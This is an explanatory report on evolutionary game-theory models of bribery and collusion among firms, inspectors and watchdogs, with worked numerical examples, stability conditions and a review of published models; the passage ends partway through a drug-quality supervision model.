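# When honest reporting survives: evolutionary games of collusion among firms, regulators and watchdogs

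## The players, collusion, and what evolutionary stability means

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the successful ones multiply. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain why so many animal fights end in display rather than injury, and economists later applied it to people and firms. Modellers have since used it to study collusion in enforcement, where a firm that breaks a rule pays the inspector not to report the breach. They ask whether honest reporting can spread among inspectors who face such offers, and whether it lasts once it has spread.

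In an invented example, a factory has a smokestack, and the law limits its emissions. Filters that keep the factory under the limit cost it c each year. Once a year, a tester measures the emissions and sends the reading to the environment agency. The people who live down the road have no instruments, but they can smell the smoke, photograph it and call a newspaper.

The factory is the firm and the tester is the inspector. The residents are the watchdog, an outside party that may report what the inspector has hidden. The agency is the higher authority, which sets the tester's fee, the fines and any reward for a tip-off. In most of these models the agency fixes these amounts and the other three react to them, so the agency is not really a player. A bank and its auditor have much the same relationship as the factory and its tester, and so do an AI developer and the outside evaluator who tests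 its systems.

Collusion here means a deal between the firm and the inspector. The factory leaves the filters out, saves their cost c, and gives the tester a benefit b for recording a clean reading. The benefit can be cash or next year's contract. If the filters cost 5 and the tester wants 3, the factory still gains 2 before any fines. The deal's survival depends on the joint gain, which is what the two make together by cheating and hiding it, minus the penalties they can expect. The bribe doesn't change the joint gain because it only moves money from one to the other. Honest reporting means that the tester states the true reading, or that the residents state what they know about the factory and the tester.

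Economists more often use the word "collusion" for cartels, in which rivals in the same trade agree to keep prices up at their customers' expense. A cartel is always under threat from its own members, since any of them can profit by undercutting the rest. A factory and its tester are not rivals. They collude when the tester sells the factory a false statement, which deceives the agency. Cartel members can also all come from one population of similar firms, while firms and inspectors form two populations that do different jobs, and this difference matters a good deal in the mathematics.

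### Copying in place of calculation

Nothing described so far requires evolutionary game theory. A classical game theorist would write down each party's payoff from every combination of choices (a single number for everything it gains and loses), assume that everybody knows these numbers and reasons flawlessly, and solve for the outcome. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out, the classical theory needs people to have consistent preferences over an uncountable infinity of gambles, while real people in experiments sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A tester with forty stacks to visit this year adjusts her behaviour based on what she earned and what she hears about how her colleagues got on, rather than solving for an equilibrium.

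Evolutionary models need only that last part. In the standard version, each inspector occasionally picks a colleague at random and compares earnings. If the colleague earned more, the inspector adopts the colleague's way of working with a probability proportional to the gap; otherwise she carries on as before. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls this rule pairwise proportional imitation and derives from it the replicator equation, which nearly all inspection models use. The equation describes the average change in a very large population. With few inspectors, chance also matters, and Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof that the random copying converges to this equation as the population grows.

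Copying probably describes bribery less well than it describes open choices, such as which measuring instrument to buy, because an inspector can copy only what she can see, and people hide bribes. She may notice a colleague's new kitchen without knowing who paid for it, but the whole trade hears when a colleague loses his licence. Inspectors would then see the penalties for corruption more readily than the gains, and honesty would do better than the equation predicts. In an office where everyone takes bribes and talks about it, honesty could do worse than predicted.

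Another limit of copying is that nobody can imitate a behaviour that nobody practises. If every inspector starts out honest, the equation keeps them all honest for ever, however large the bribes. To test whether honesty is stable, modellers therefore add a few bribe-takers and see whether they multiply or die out.

### The replicator equation, with numbers

Let x be the share of inspectors who report honestly, so that a share 1 − x takes bribes. Write H for the payoff of an honest inspector and T for the payoff of one who takes bribes. The replicator equation for two strategies is then

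dx/dt = x(1 − x)(H − T)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the honest share, x, changes. The factors on the right come from the copying rule. A bribe-taker can become honest only when she is the one comparing, which happens in proportion to 1 − x, and the colleague she picks is honest, which happens in proportion to x. The product x(1 − x) is therefore the rate at which the two kinds meet. It is largest when x is one half and falls to zero at both ends, where there are either no honest colleagues to copy or no bribe-takers left to convert. The last factor, H − T, is positive when honesty pays better, so the honest share grows, and negative when bribes pay better, so it shrinks. The larger the gap, the faster the change.

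*Evolutionary Game Theory* (Cressman and Apaloo, 2016) gives the version for any number of strategies, known as the replicator dynamics. Each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With two strategies, the honest payoff exceeds the average by (1 − x)(H − T), which leads to the equation above.

Now some numbers. Every inspector receives the same ordinary fee, so it cancels out, and H can stand at zero. The bribe is 3. If somebody exposes the deal, the inspector pays a penalty of 6 but keeps the bribe. With q as the probability of exposure, the bribe-taker expects T = 3 − 6q, and so

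H − T = 6q − 3

An inspector in this position does better by staying honest only if q, the probability of exposure, is greater than one half. More generally, q has to exceed the bribe divided by the penalty.

The threshold depends on whether the agency also confiscates the bribe from anyone it catches. If it does, the bribe-taker expects 3(1 − q) − 6q = 3 − 9q, and the threshold drops from one half to one third. Two models with the same bribe and the same fine can therefore give different thresholds just because only one of them includes confiscation.

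With the original numbers, suppose half the inspectors are honest and q is 0.6. The honest share then grows at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 per unit of time, so it rises from 50% to about 51.5% in a tenth of a unit. If q is 0.4, it falls at the same speed. Running the equation for five units from the same starting point gives the following.

| Chance of exposure (q) | Payoff difference (H − T) | Honest share after 5 units, starting from 50% |
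|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.60 | 5% |
| 0.49 | −0.06 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.51 | +0.06 | 57% |
| 0.60 | +0.60 | 95% |

The threshold decides where the population ends up, but close to it the journey is slow. At q = 0.51 honesty wins eventually, though anyone who looked in after five units would see a trade that is still more than two-fifths corrupt. (A "unit" has no fixed length in months or years. It depends on how often inspectors compare notes and how readily they switch.)

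### Nash, strict Nash and evolutionary stability

In the example, q was given. In the full problem, q depends on what residents do, which depends on what inspectors do, which depends on what factories offer, so any conclusion about honesty has to account for all three groups at once. To reach one, modellers need a few definitions from game theory.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In a strict Nash equilibrium, anybody who does so ends up worse off. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the difference matters. Two players meet and each picks strategy 1 or strategy 2. If both pick strategy 1, each gets a payoff of 2. Otherwise each gets a payoff of 1. A population in which everyone plays strategy 2 is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone player who switches to strategy 1 still gets a payoff of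 1. But that player does no worse than the others, so selection doesn't remove strategy 1. Once enough players have switched to meet one another, they get a payoff of 2 when they do, and strategy 1 takes over.

The biologist John Maynard Smith wanted a definition that would rule such cases out. For a single population, a strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, against every possible mutant strategy, it passes one of two tests:

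- Against the established strategy, the established strategy earns strictly more than the mutant does.
- The two tie in that contest, but the established strategy does better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind.

Either way, a small group of mutants dies out. Every strict Nash equilibrium passes the first test. The second is a kind of tie-break.

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) can leave a population worse off than another strategy would. A note in *A three-player game model for promoting enterprise green technology innovation*, an applied model of firms under media coverage, is therefore wrong in general to describe an ESS as bringing the population more benefit than other strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Sandholm uses, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, yet defection is the ESS because it gives the individual a higher payoff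 whatever the other player does. Collusion between firms and inspectors can likewise be evolutionarily stable while leaving the public worse off for as long as it lasts.

A game can also have several stable states, and then the outcome depends on where the population starts. Suppose that a colleague re-checks each inspector's work, and that only an honest colleague exposes a bribe. The chance of exposure q is then equal to the honest share x, and with the same bribe and penalty as before the equation becomes

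dx/dt = x(1 − x)(6x − 3)

If more than half the inspectors are honest at the start, the honest share rises towards 100%, and if fewer than half are, it falls towards zero. The set of starting points that lead to a given stable state is that state's basin of attraction, so the basin of honesty is everything above one half. Two countries with identical fines and bribes could end up with honest inspectors in one and corrupt inspectors in the other, purely because of their histories. A bigger penalty would widen the basin of honesty. With a penalty of 12 instead of 6, the honest share would rise towards 100% from any start above one quarter.

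### Why separate populations leave no room for ties

Firms, inspectors and watchdogs have different roles, and this changes what evolutionary stability requires. Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, a reprint of a 1980 paper, proved that when two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure, meaning it involves no randomising between actions. Cressman and Apaloo credit the same 1980 paper with the sharper result that modellers of inspection rely on: if payoffs depend only on what the other roles do, a combination of strategies is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

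The reason is that the second test can no longer break ties. Suppose an established, honest kind of inspector and a mutant kind earn exactly the same against the current firms. To pass the second test, the honest kind would have to do better than the mutant once it faces mutants. But inspectors never face other inspectors, so both kinds keep meeting the same firms and earning the same. In the short proof in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011), the second test reduces to requiring that a number be smaller than itself. The honest kind is therefore stable only if it earns strictly more than the mutant against the current firms.

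The Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of animals contesting a resource, shows how much separate roles change which outcomes are stable. Hawks fight and doves retreat, and the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the resource. In a single population, a mixture of the two is stable because hawks meet and injure each other more often when they become too common. If the animals are instead divided into owners and intruders, owners never meet other owners, so a surplus of hawkish owners doesn't hurt owners and the mixture is no longer stable. Geritz finds that the only stable outcomes are for owners to fight and intruders to retreat, or the reverse. If the harm from an injury exactly equals the value of the resource, the game with roles has no stable outcome.

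A steady mixture of honest and corrupt inspectors therefore cannot be an ESS as long as inspectors' earnings depend only on firms and watchdogs. For 70% to stay honest and 30% to stay corrupt, both ways of working must pay the same, or inspectors would switch, but that tie rules out evolutionary stability. Cressman and Apaloo call the result unsatisfactory because it makes the concept so restrictive. It also fits poorly with the idea that many real trades have a persistent corrupt minority. Such a minority might still arise if the population circles around the mixed state without settling on it, or if inspectors directly affect one another's earnings, as in the re-checking example, because the equivalence with strict Nash no longer holds there.

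The payoff difference can be zero for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that the payoffs exactly balance, as at q = 0.5 in the table, and any small change in the fine ends the tie. The other, more troublesome reason is that nobody offers a bribe. If every factory has fitted its filters, an inspector who would take a bribe earns exactly what an honest inspector earns. Raising the penalty from 6 to 600 makes no difference, because nobody is paying it. The replicator equation then gives dx/dt = 0 at every value of x, and in a real, finite workforce the honest share wanders as people retire and others replace them. This wandering among strategies with equal payoffs is called neutral drift.

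A decline in the share of honest testers does no visible harm at first. Suppose that filters cost 5, that a factory without them pays a fine of 10 if it meets an honest tester, and that it pays a bribe of 3 and no fine if it meets a corrupt one. If x is the share of honest testers and we ignore the residents, a factory that cheats gains an average of −5x + 2(1 − x), or 2 − 7x, compared with one that keeps its filters. While more than two-sevenths of testers are honest, cheating loses money and every factory keeps its filters. The honest share could drift from 100% down to 30% without a single false reading. Below two-sevenths, cheating becomes profitable, and by then most testers would accept a bribe.

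## When honest reporting is stable: a three-population model worked through

An agency can stop this drift in testers' honesty by re-inspecting some factories at random and penalising any tester who skipped the work. The model below includes such back-checks and lets firms, inspectors and watchdogs respond to one another. It is an illustration invented for this report and is small enough to solve by hand.

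Each population has two strategies. A share x of firms comply with the rule and the rest cheat. A share y of inspectors inspect firms and report honestly. The others skip the inspection, certify the firm as clean, and take a bribe if the firm is cheating. A share z of watchdogs look into firms and report any collusion they find, while the rest stay silent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
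| c | Firm's cost of complying | 5 |
| F | Fine for cheating | 8 |
| b | Bribe | 3 |
| P | Inspector's penalty when a watchdog exposes the deal | 6 |
| q | Chance that a watchdog's report succeeds | 0.5 |
| e | Inspector's cost of an honest inspection | 1 |
| a | Chance of a back-check | 0.3 |
| S | Inspector's penalty for failing a back-check | 4 |
| k | Watchdog's cost of reporting | 2 |
| R | Watchdog's reward for exposing collusion | 3 or 5 |

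### The three payoff differences

A firm that complies pays c. A firm that cheats pays the fine F if it meets an honest inspector, which happens with probability y. If it meets a corrupt one it pays the bribe b, and it pays the fine as well if a watchdog reports the deal successfully, which happens with probability zq. Complying therefore beats cheating by

−c + yF + (1 − y)(b + zqF)

An honest inspector spends e on the inspection. A corrupt inspector saves e but loses S whenever a back-check catches her, which costs her aS on average. If the firm is cheating she also collects b, and she pays the penalty P with probability zq. Honesty therefore beats corruption by

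aS − e + (1 − x)(zqP − b)

The part outside the brackets, aS − e, doesn't depend on what firms do. When every firm complies, the rest of the expression is zero, but an honest inspector is still ahead by 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and this small margin is enough to stop the drift.

A watchdog who investigates pays k whether or not there is anything to find. Collusion exists only where a cheating firm meets a corrupt inspector, in a share (1 − x)(1 − y) of cases, so reporting beats silence by

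(1 − x)(1 − y)qR − k

These payoffs leave out two things that matter later. A back-check penalises the inspector but not the firm, and nobody can bribe the watchdog.

### Testing the corners

Each share follows the replicator equation. For firms, dx/dt is x(1 − x) times the firm's payoff difference, and the equations for y and z have the same form. The system has eight corners, which are states where all members of each population (firms, inspectors and watchdogs) act alike.

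A corner is stable if the populations return to it after a small disturbance. The test uses the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each share affects every share's rate of change. The table's eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow, so if they are all negative, the disturbances shrink and the corner is stable.

At a corner, x(1 − x) is zero, so a small change in y or z has no effect on dx/dt. The derivative of dx/dt with respect to x is (1 − 2x) times the firm's payoff difference. The same holds for the other two populations. The eigenvalues are therefore the three payoff differences, each multiplied by −1 if everyone in that population plays the honest strategy and by +1 if nobody does.

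The firm's eigenvalue, for example, is negative when the strategy that all firms use at the corner, whether complying or cheating, has a higher payoff than the alternative. All three eigenvalues are therefore negative exactly when the corner is a strict Nash equilibrium. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, set out the general result that, for any number of populations, the states to which the replicator equation returns after every small disturbance are exactly the strict Nash equilibria.

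Theorists disagree about how to define an evolutionarily stable strategy when players have separate roles. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares three families of definitions, which differ in whether the established strategies must beat the mutants in every population, in total across populations, or in at least one population. A strict Nash equilibrium satisfies all of them, so a corner that passes the test above is evolutionarily stable under any of these definitions.

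Applying the test to all eight corners gives these conditions.

| Firms | Inspectors | Watchdogs | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Honest | Silent | F > c and aS > e |
| Cheat | Corrupt | Silent | c > b, b > aS − e and k > qR |
| Cheat | Corrupt | Report | c > b + qF, b > aS − e + qP and qR > k |
| Cheat | Honest | Silent | c > F and aS > b + e |
| Comply | Corrupt | Silent | b > c and e > aS |
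| The three other corners, all with reporting watchdogs | | | Never |

The state in which all three parties are honest and active is never stable. If firms comply and inspectors are honest, a watchdog who keeps investigating loses 2 and finds nothing, so watchdogs stop investigating. The best stable state is therefore the one in the first row, with compliant firms, honest inspectors and silent watchdogs. For it to be stable, the fine must exceed the cost of complying, and a lazy inspector must lose more from back-checks than she saves by avoiding the work. Neither the watchdog's reward nor the penalty P affects its stability.

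The second row, full collusion, is more worrying because neither the fine F nor the penalty P appears in its conditions. When watchdogs are silent and inspectors are corrupt, nobody pays either one. A government could triple both and full collusion would remain as stable as before.

In the third row, watchdogs report, but collusion continues because it is profitable enough to absorb the penalties. In the fourth, firms break the rules openly and pay the fine as a business expense. In the fifth, inspectors are corrupt, but firms comply because compliance costs less than the bribes inspectors demand.

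### What the numbers give

With the values above, the honest state is stable if a exceeds e/S, which is 0.25, and full collusion is stable until R exceeds k/q, which is 4. The last three states that the table lists as possibly stable all fail their stability conditions. The reward R and the back-check rate a therefore determine which of four cases applies.

| | R = 3 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3 | Honest state and full collusion both stable | Only the honest state stable |
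| a = 0.2 | Only full collusion stable | No corner stable |

When no corner is stable, the populations keep moving, and where they go depends on how people learn.

In the top-left case, both states are stable, and the outcome depends on where the populations start. With R = 3, a watchdog expects at most 1.5 from a report that costs 2, so reporting dies out from any starting point. After that, a firm does better by complying if more than 40% of inspectors are honest, but an inspector does better by being honest only if more than 93% of firms comply. Solving the equations shows that if half of firms comply at the start and no watchdogs report, the populations reach the honest state only if about 75% of inspectors start out honest. If 90% of firms comply at the start, 45% is enough. More frequent back-checks would help by lowering the 93% threshold, which falls to two-thirds at a = 0.5.

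In the top-right case, a population that starts near full collusion doesn't reach the honest state, even though that state is the only stable corner. Reporting is profitable at first, so watchdogs begin to report. Once more than half of them do, cheating costs a firm more than 5 and firms begin to comply. Once more than a fifth of firms comply, collusion is too rare for the reward to cover the watchdog's cost, so reporting declines and cheating increases again. This cycle continues indefinitely, with 20% of firms complying and 50% of watchdogs reporting on average.

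Inspectors stay corrupt throughout. At those averages the inspector's payoff difference is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 3) = −1, so bribe-taking still pays better and honest inspectors die out. (We can use the averages because compliance and reporting are uncorrelated over a full cycle.) The penalty P would have to rise from 6 to more than 11 before honest inspectors could spread. P therefore matters once watchdogs are reporting, although it is irrelevant to both stable states in the table above. Even if honesty is "the only stable corner", a corrupt trade may not be able to get there.

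### Bargaining over the bribe

The bribe has been stuck at 3 so far, which is unrealistic. If watchdogs become more active, a firm and an inspector who both still want a deal can change the price. The firm will pay at most its saving from cheating minus the fine it expects, c − zqF. The inspector will accept nothing below aS − e + zqP, which covers her expected penalties less the work she avoids. The difference between the two is the joint gain from collusion:

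c + e − aS − zq(F + P)

The bribe has dropped out of this expression. With the example's numbers the joint gain is 4.8 − 14zq.

| Chance of exposure (zq) | Least the inspector accepts | Most the firm pays | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 3.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.34 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 2.60 | 1.80 | −0.80 |

Collusion therefore remains profitable until the chance of exposure reaches about 0.34. Only half of reports succeed, so 69% of watchdogs must report to reach that level. With a fixed bribe of 3, the firm stops colluding at a chance of 0.25, even though both sides would have accepted any bribe between 1.70 and 3. A model with a fixed bribe can thus overstate how effective watchdogs would be if the two sides could negotiate.

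Assuming a fixed bribe can also make back-checks look more effective than they are. At a fixed bribe of 3, back-checks alone break up full collusion once aS exceeds 4, but if the bribe is bargained, aS has to exceed c + e, which is 6. With S at 4, that is impossible even if the agency re-inspects every firm. An agency would do better to let the back-check expose the firm too, so that the firm pays F whenever the inspector pays S. With silent watchdogs, the joint gain would then fall from 4.8 to 2.4, and re-inspecting just over half of all firms would eliminate it.

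Economists studied this joint gain long before evolutionary modellers did. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) gives the example of a production engineer who samples the pieces a worker makes and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between them, a fixed salary for the engineer gets him truthful reports at no extra cost, since she gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can pay her secretly, any wage cut tied to a bad report gives the two of them a reason to submit a good one and share the wages the worker keeps. In the extreme case where the owner observes nothing else about quality, he has no reason to hire the engineer.

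That extreme case depends on the owner having no other source of information. In the three-population model the agency has two, the back-checks and the watchdogs, and both reduce the joint gain. Tirole also expects most hidden payments to be non-monetary, and argues that long relationships help people keep such bargains. He uses this to explain why organisations bring in consultants for short periods and rotate civil servants between posts.

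### Higher fines and more expensive silence

In the joint gain, a higher fine always makes collusion less attractive. Yet Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, find a drawback. They study shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager, and show that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. Preventing collusion then costs the shareholders more, so it isn't in their interest to push deterrence to the maximum, even if they can punish without limit. (They don't conclude that punishment should be light, since they also find that auditors are useful only when the manager has a lot to lose.)

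The two results are compatible because they concern deals made at different times. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006), which builds on Tirole's 1986 formal model, distinguishes two kinds of collusion. In ex ante collusion, the firm pays the inspector not to look. In ex post collusion, it pays her to misreport what she has found. The three-population model has the ex ante kind, in which the firm can still choose to comply, so the most it will pay is based on the compliance cost of 5.

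A firm that has already cheated, and whose inspector has found out, no longer has that choice. If no watchdogs are reporting, it will pay up to the full fine of 8 for the inspector's silence. Doubling the fine to 16 doubles the most it will pay. It also makes a deal planned in advance harder to sustain, because a 0.22 chance of exposure is then enough to eliminate the joint gain, down from 0.34. So a higher fine discourages firms from planning to cheat, but it also leads firms that have cheated anyway to offer inspectors larger bribes.

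The larger temptation can sometimes improve compliance. Suppose the inspector and a firm caught cheating settle on a bribe halfway between her minimum and the firm's maximum. She needs at least 1.2 to cover the back-check and the firm will pay up to 8, so the bribe is 4.6. This is less than the cost of complying, so firms will cheat and plan to bribe her. With a fine of 16, the bribe would be 8.6, which is more than the cost of complying, and a firm that foresaw this would comply. The inspector is just as corrupt as before, but the size of the bribe now deters cheating, as in the fifth row of the table of corners.

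### Inspectors who check each other

So far we have assumed that the watchdog can't be bribed. If it can, a reward of R = 5 is too small to rule out a bribe. A watchdog that knows of a deal expects 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 from reporting it, and the colluders, who have a joint gain of 4.8 to protect, can easily offer more than 0.5 for its silence. To outbid them, the agency would have to raise the reward above 13.6, so that the expected payoff from reporting exceeds the entire joint gain.

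*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) addresses the same difficulty with a single corruptible supervisor. To keep her honest by rewards alone, the higher authority must pay her as much as the agent stands to lose, so she ends up with all the money her report recovers. Kofman and Lawarree instead propose sending two supervisors at once to check each other. If their reports differ, the truthful supervisor has evidence to prove hers, and the authority rewards her and penalizes the liar.

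This turns the supervisors' position into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if they both lied and kept their bribes, but each does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Telling the truth is the better choice if the penalty is at least as large as the bribe and the reward is larger than the bribe. Since the agent now has to bribe two people with the same money, neither bribe can exceed half of what is at stake, and the reward and penalty can be correspondingly small.

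The reward explains the improvement over the earlier example of colleagues who re-check one another, where honesty spread only when more than half were honest at the start. Adding a reward of 4 for exposing a corrupt colleague to that example changes the payoff difference from 6x − 3 to 1 + 2x, where x is the honest share. This is positive for every x, so honesty now spreads from any starting share above zero.

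Sending two inspectors everywhere is expensive, and Kofman and Lawarree suspect this is why the arrangement is rare. It also fails if the inspectors can talk to each other, and repeated meetings make collusion more likely. A cheaper option is to send the second inspector only sometimes and raise the penalty to compensate. Under their assumptions, this doesn't work if inspectors always know whether they are first or second, or if they never know. It does work if the authority sometimes tells the second inspector her position and doesn't tell the firm whether it has. A second inspector who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can earn a reward by exposing the deal, so she demands a larger bribe than a firm that has already paid once is willing to pay.

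Uncertainty about the price defeats the firm there. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) studies whether an authority can create such uncertainty with only one monitor, by randomly varying her incentives and keeping them secret from the person she monitors. The three-population model suggests why this can work. Suppose that no watchdogs are reporting and that back-checks cost a corrupt inspector 4.47 on average. She will then accept any bribe above 3.47. The firm would rather pay slightly more than 3.47 than bear a compliance cost of 5, so they collude.

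Now suppose the agency exposes a third of inspectors to an average cost of only 1.2 and the rest to 6.1. The average is still 4.47. But firms can't tell who is who:

- A firm that offers just over 0.2 succeeds with a third of inspectors and pays the fine of 8 otherwise, for an average cost of about 5.4.
- A firm that offers just over 5.1 succeeds with everyone, and pays 5.1.

Either way it would be cheaper to comply. Uniform back-checks would have needed an average penalty above 6 to achieve the same.

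The joint-gain condition therefore assumes that each side knows what the other will accept. In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) prove that, in their setting, an authority can completely undo the harm from collusion by creating private information between agent and supervisor. Ortner and Chassang conclude more cautiously that whether random incentives are best depends on what the two sides already know privately about each other, which the authority usually can't observe.

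Any scheme that pays inspectors to refuse bribes has a further cost. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that an authority that can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to pay the honest ones too, even though they would have refused anyway. If few auditors are dishonest, tolerating some collusion may be cheaper, although each corrupt auditor then weakens deterrence.

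### When a colluder informs on its partner

The two parties to a bribe hold the best evidence of it, so an authority might offer a reward to whichever of them comes forward. Competition authorities have long done something similar with cartels. The United States set up a leniency programme in 1978 and revised it in 1993 to give the first firm to confess full amnesty from fines. The European Union started its own programme in 1996.

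Whether an inspector takes such an offer depends on what she would be giving up. With silent watchdogs and a bribe of 3, corruption earns her 2.8 a year more than honest work. Let δ (delta) be her discount factor, the value to her today of one unit of money next year. If she informs after pocketing this year's bribe, she loses all the future ones, so she stays silent as long as

δ/(1 − δ) × 2.8 > reward

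where the reward includes any penalty from which the amnesty saves her this year. At δ = 0.5 a reward of 2.8 is enough to tempt her. At δ = 0.9 it takes 25.2, and at δ = 0.95 it takes 53.2. An inspector who expects to deal with the same firm for decades is therefore very expensive to turn, while one who retires next month will inform for almost nothing. This is the same reasoning that led Tirole to recommend short relationships.

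The authority needs to tempt only one of the two to inform. The firm gains 2 a year from the deal, so at δ = 0.9 it would inform for a reward of just over 18. The pair could guard against this by lowering the bribe to 2.6, which splits the joint gain equally, and then neither would inform for less than 21.6. Differences in patience also help the authority, since the less patient partner will inform for a smaller reward. A research summary from Columbia Business School describes a related finding that collusion in teams is harder to establish when a patient employee is paired with an impatient one.

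Amnesty without a reward does much less. If watchdogs are silent, it saves the inspector only the 1.2 that she expects to lose to back-checks. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2006), in *The impact of leniency and whistle-blowing programs on cartels*, reach the same conclusion about cartels. Reduced fines matter only when the expected fine is already large, and in that case the cartel was fragile anyway. For a cartel that would otherwise survive, they derive the smallest reward that makes a member inform:

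δ/(1 − δ) × (M − C) − (D − M)

M is a firm's yearly profit in the cartel after expected fines, C is its profit under competition, and D is its profit in a year when it secretly undercuts the others. D includes no fine because a firm that informs pays none. The first term is the future profit the firm loses by informing. The second is what it gains this year by undercutting its partners and escaping the expected fine, so persuading it to inform costs less. An inspector has no exact equivalent of this gain, but she comes close if the firm bribes her in advance, because she can then keep the money and report the truth.

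A textbook market in Espinola-Arredondo and Munoz-Garcia (2025), in *Environmental Policy*, a recent extension of this model, supplies some numbers. With two firms, no production costs and no audits, the three profits are in the proportions M = 125, C = 111 and D = 141. At δ = 0.9 the reward has to be about 109, less than one year's cartel profit. At δ = 0.99 it has to be almost eleven years' profit. (The extension itself concerns emission fees. They turn out to make cartels easier to break up, so authorities can offer smaller rewards in industries that pay them.)

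### Paying for the rewards

Rewards of this size need funding. Aubert and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo to reward only the first party to inform, by giving it all the fines the others pay. If the maximum fine is high enough, this deters every cartel at no cost to the authority. In the three-population model, the firm's fine of 8 would cover the inspector's reward only if her discount factor were below about 0.74.

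A large reward also creates a new way to cheat. The firm can deliberately break the rule, have the inspector inform on it, and split the reward with the inspector. The firm saves 5 and pays a fine of 8, so any reward above 3 covers its net loss. Aubert and colleagues consider a cartel version, in which firms take turns informing on each other, and dismiss it as unrealistic because authorities watch an industry closely after the first report. That seems right about repeated fraud, but later scrutiny does not stop a pair who plan to do it only once. Preventing that with a reward of just over 25 would require a fine of more than 30. Kofman and Lawarree avoid the problem by assuming the reward is always smaller than what the agent loses.

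Aubert and colleagues prefer to pay individual employees. Several people usually have to know about the collusion, and the firm has to buy each person's silence even if only the first to report gets a bounty. Suppose the bounty is 10 and δ is 0.9. An employee who will leave at the end of the year wants 10 to keep quiet. A permanent employee will accept 1 a year for as long as the payments continue, because that stream is worth 10 today. Five permanent employees who know about the bribe would still cost the firm 5 a year, more than the joint gain of 4.8.

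If all of a cartel's employees are permanent, a bounty makes the cartel less profitable but no less stable, because a firm that breaks the agreement still has to pay its own staff for their silence. If the bounty is combined with an amnesty for the firm, the firm can escape both the fine and the hush money by confessing first. The two together can destroy a cartel that would survive either one alone. Aubert and colleagues also expect that, as a side effect, firms will try to keep employees who know too much from leaving.

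The analysis so far assumes that informers face no retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study the case where the person under scrutiny can threaten to retaliate against likely informers, which makes it harder for an authority to act on the reports it receives. In the three-population model, retaliation adds to the watchdog's cost k. If it raises k from 2 to 3, the reward needed to destabilise full collusion rises from 4 to 6, so a reward of 5 is no longer enough.

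## Published models of firms, inspectors and reporters, and the thresholds they report

In the models so far, a watchdog either tells the truth or keeps quiet. A real newspaper can also print a false story because it sells. *Drug Quality Co-regulation Supervision Strategy Considering Collusion Behavior With New Media Participation* (Zhang and Zhu, 2022) includes that option in a model of drug safety in China. It is one of several models that apply the replicator equation to a particular industry. It is worth working through in full because its main result about honest inspectors rests on an algebra mistake.

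### Drug firms, testing agencies and media that may distort

The model that Zhang and Zhu simulate has four populations. Drug firms make good or bad drugs. Testing agencies, the inspectors, either refuse to collude or take a bribe and forge the test record. Media outlets, the watchdogs, report truthfully or distort the facts. Local governments supervise strictly or loosely, and the central government penalises some of those that supervise too loosely.

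| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Firm's saving from making bad drugs | 7 |
| Firm's fine for bad drugs | 4 |
| Bribe to the testing agency (b) | 4 |
| Agency's cost of forging a test (g) | 1 |
| Agency's fine for collusion (P) | 3 |
| Agency's income from testing (V) | 4 |
| Agency's cost of testing (e) | 2 |
| Media revenue from a true report on a good drug | 3 |
| Media revenue from a distorted report | 5 |
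| Compensation that media pay to a defamed firm | 3 |
| Media effect, which scales every gain or loss of reputation | 0.5 |
| Reputation gained from good drugs (I) | 2 |
| Reputation lost from bad drugs (N) | 3 |
| Reputation lost by a defamed firm | 4 |
| Extra cost of strict supervision | 7 |

Two conditions must hold for the best outcome, in which firms make good drugs, agencies are honest and media report truly. The first is that the compensation media pay to a defamed firm exceeds the extra revenue from distortion. If all drugs are good, a distorted report brings in 2 more than a true one, but the defamed firm sues and receives 3, so media report truly.

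The second condition concerns the firms. A firm that makes bad drugs saves 7, pays a fine of 4, loses the reputation N and forgoes the reputation I. Good drugs therefore pay better if

4 + 0.5 × (I + N) > 7

Zhang and Zhu ran the simulation with three pairs of reputation values, which makes the condition easy to check.

| I | N | Left-hand side | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Firms make bad drugs and media distort |
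| 2 | 3 | 6.5 | Firms, agencies and media keep fluctuating |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | Firms make good drugs, agencies are honest and media report truly |

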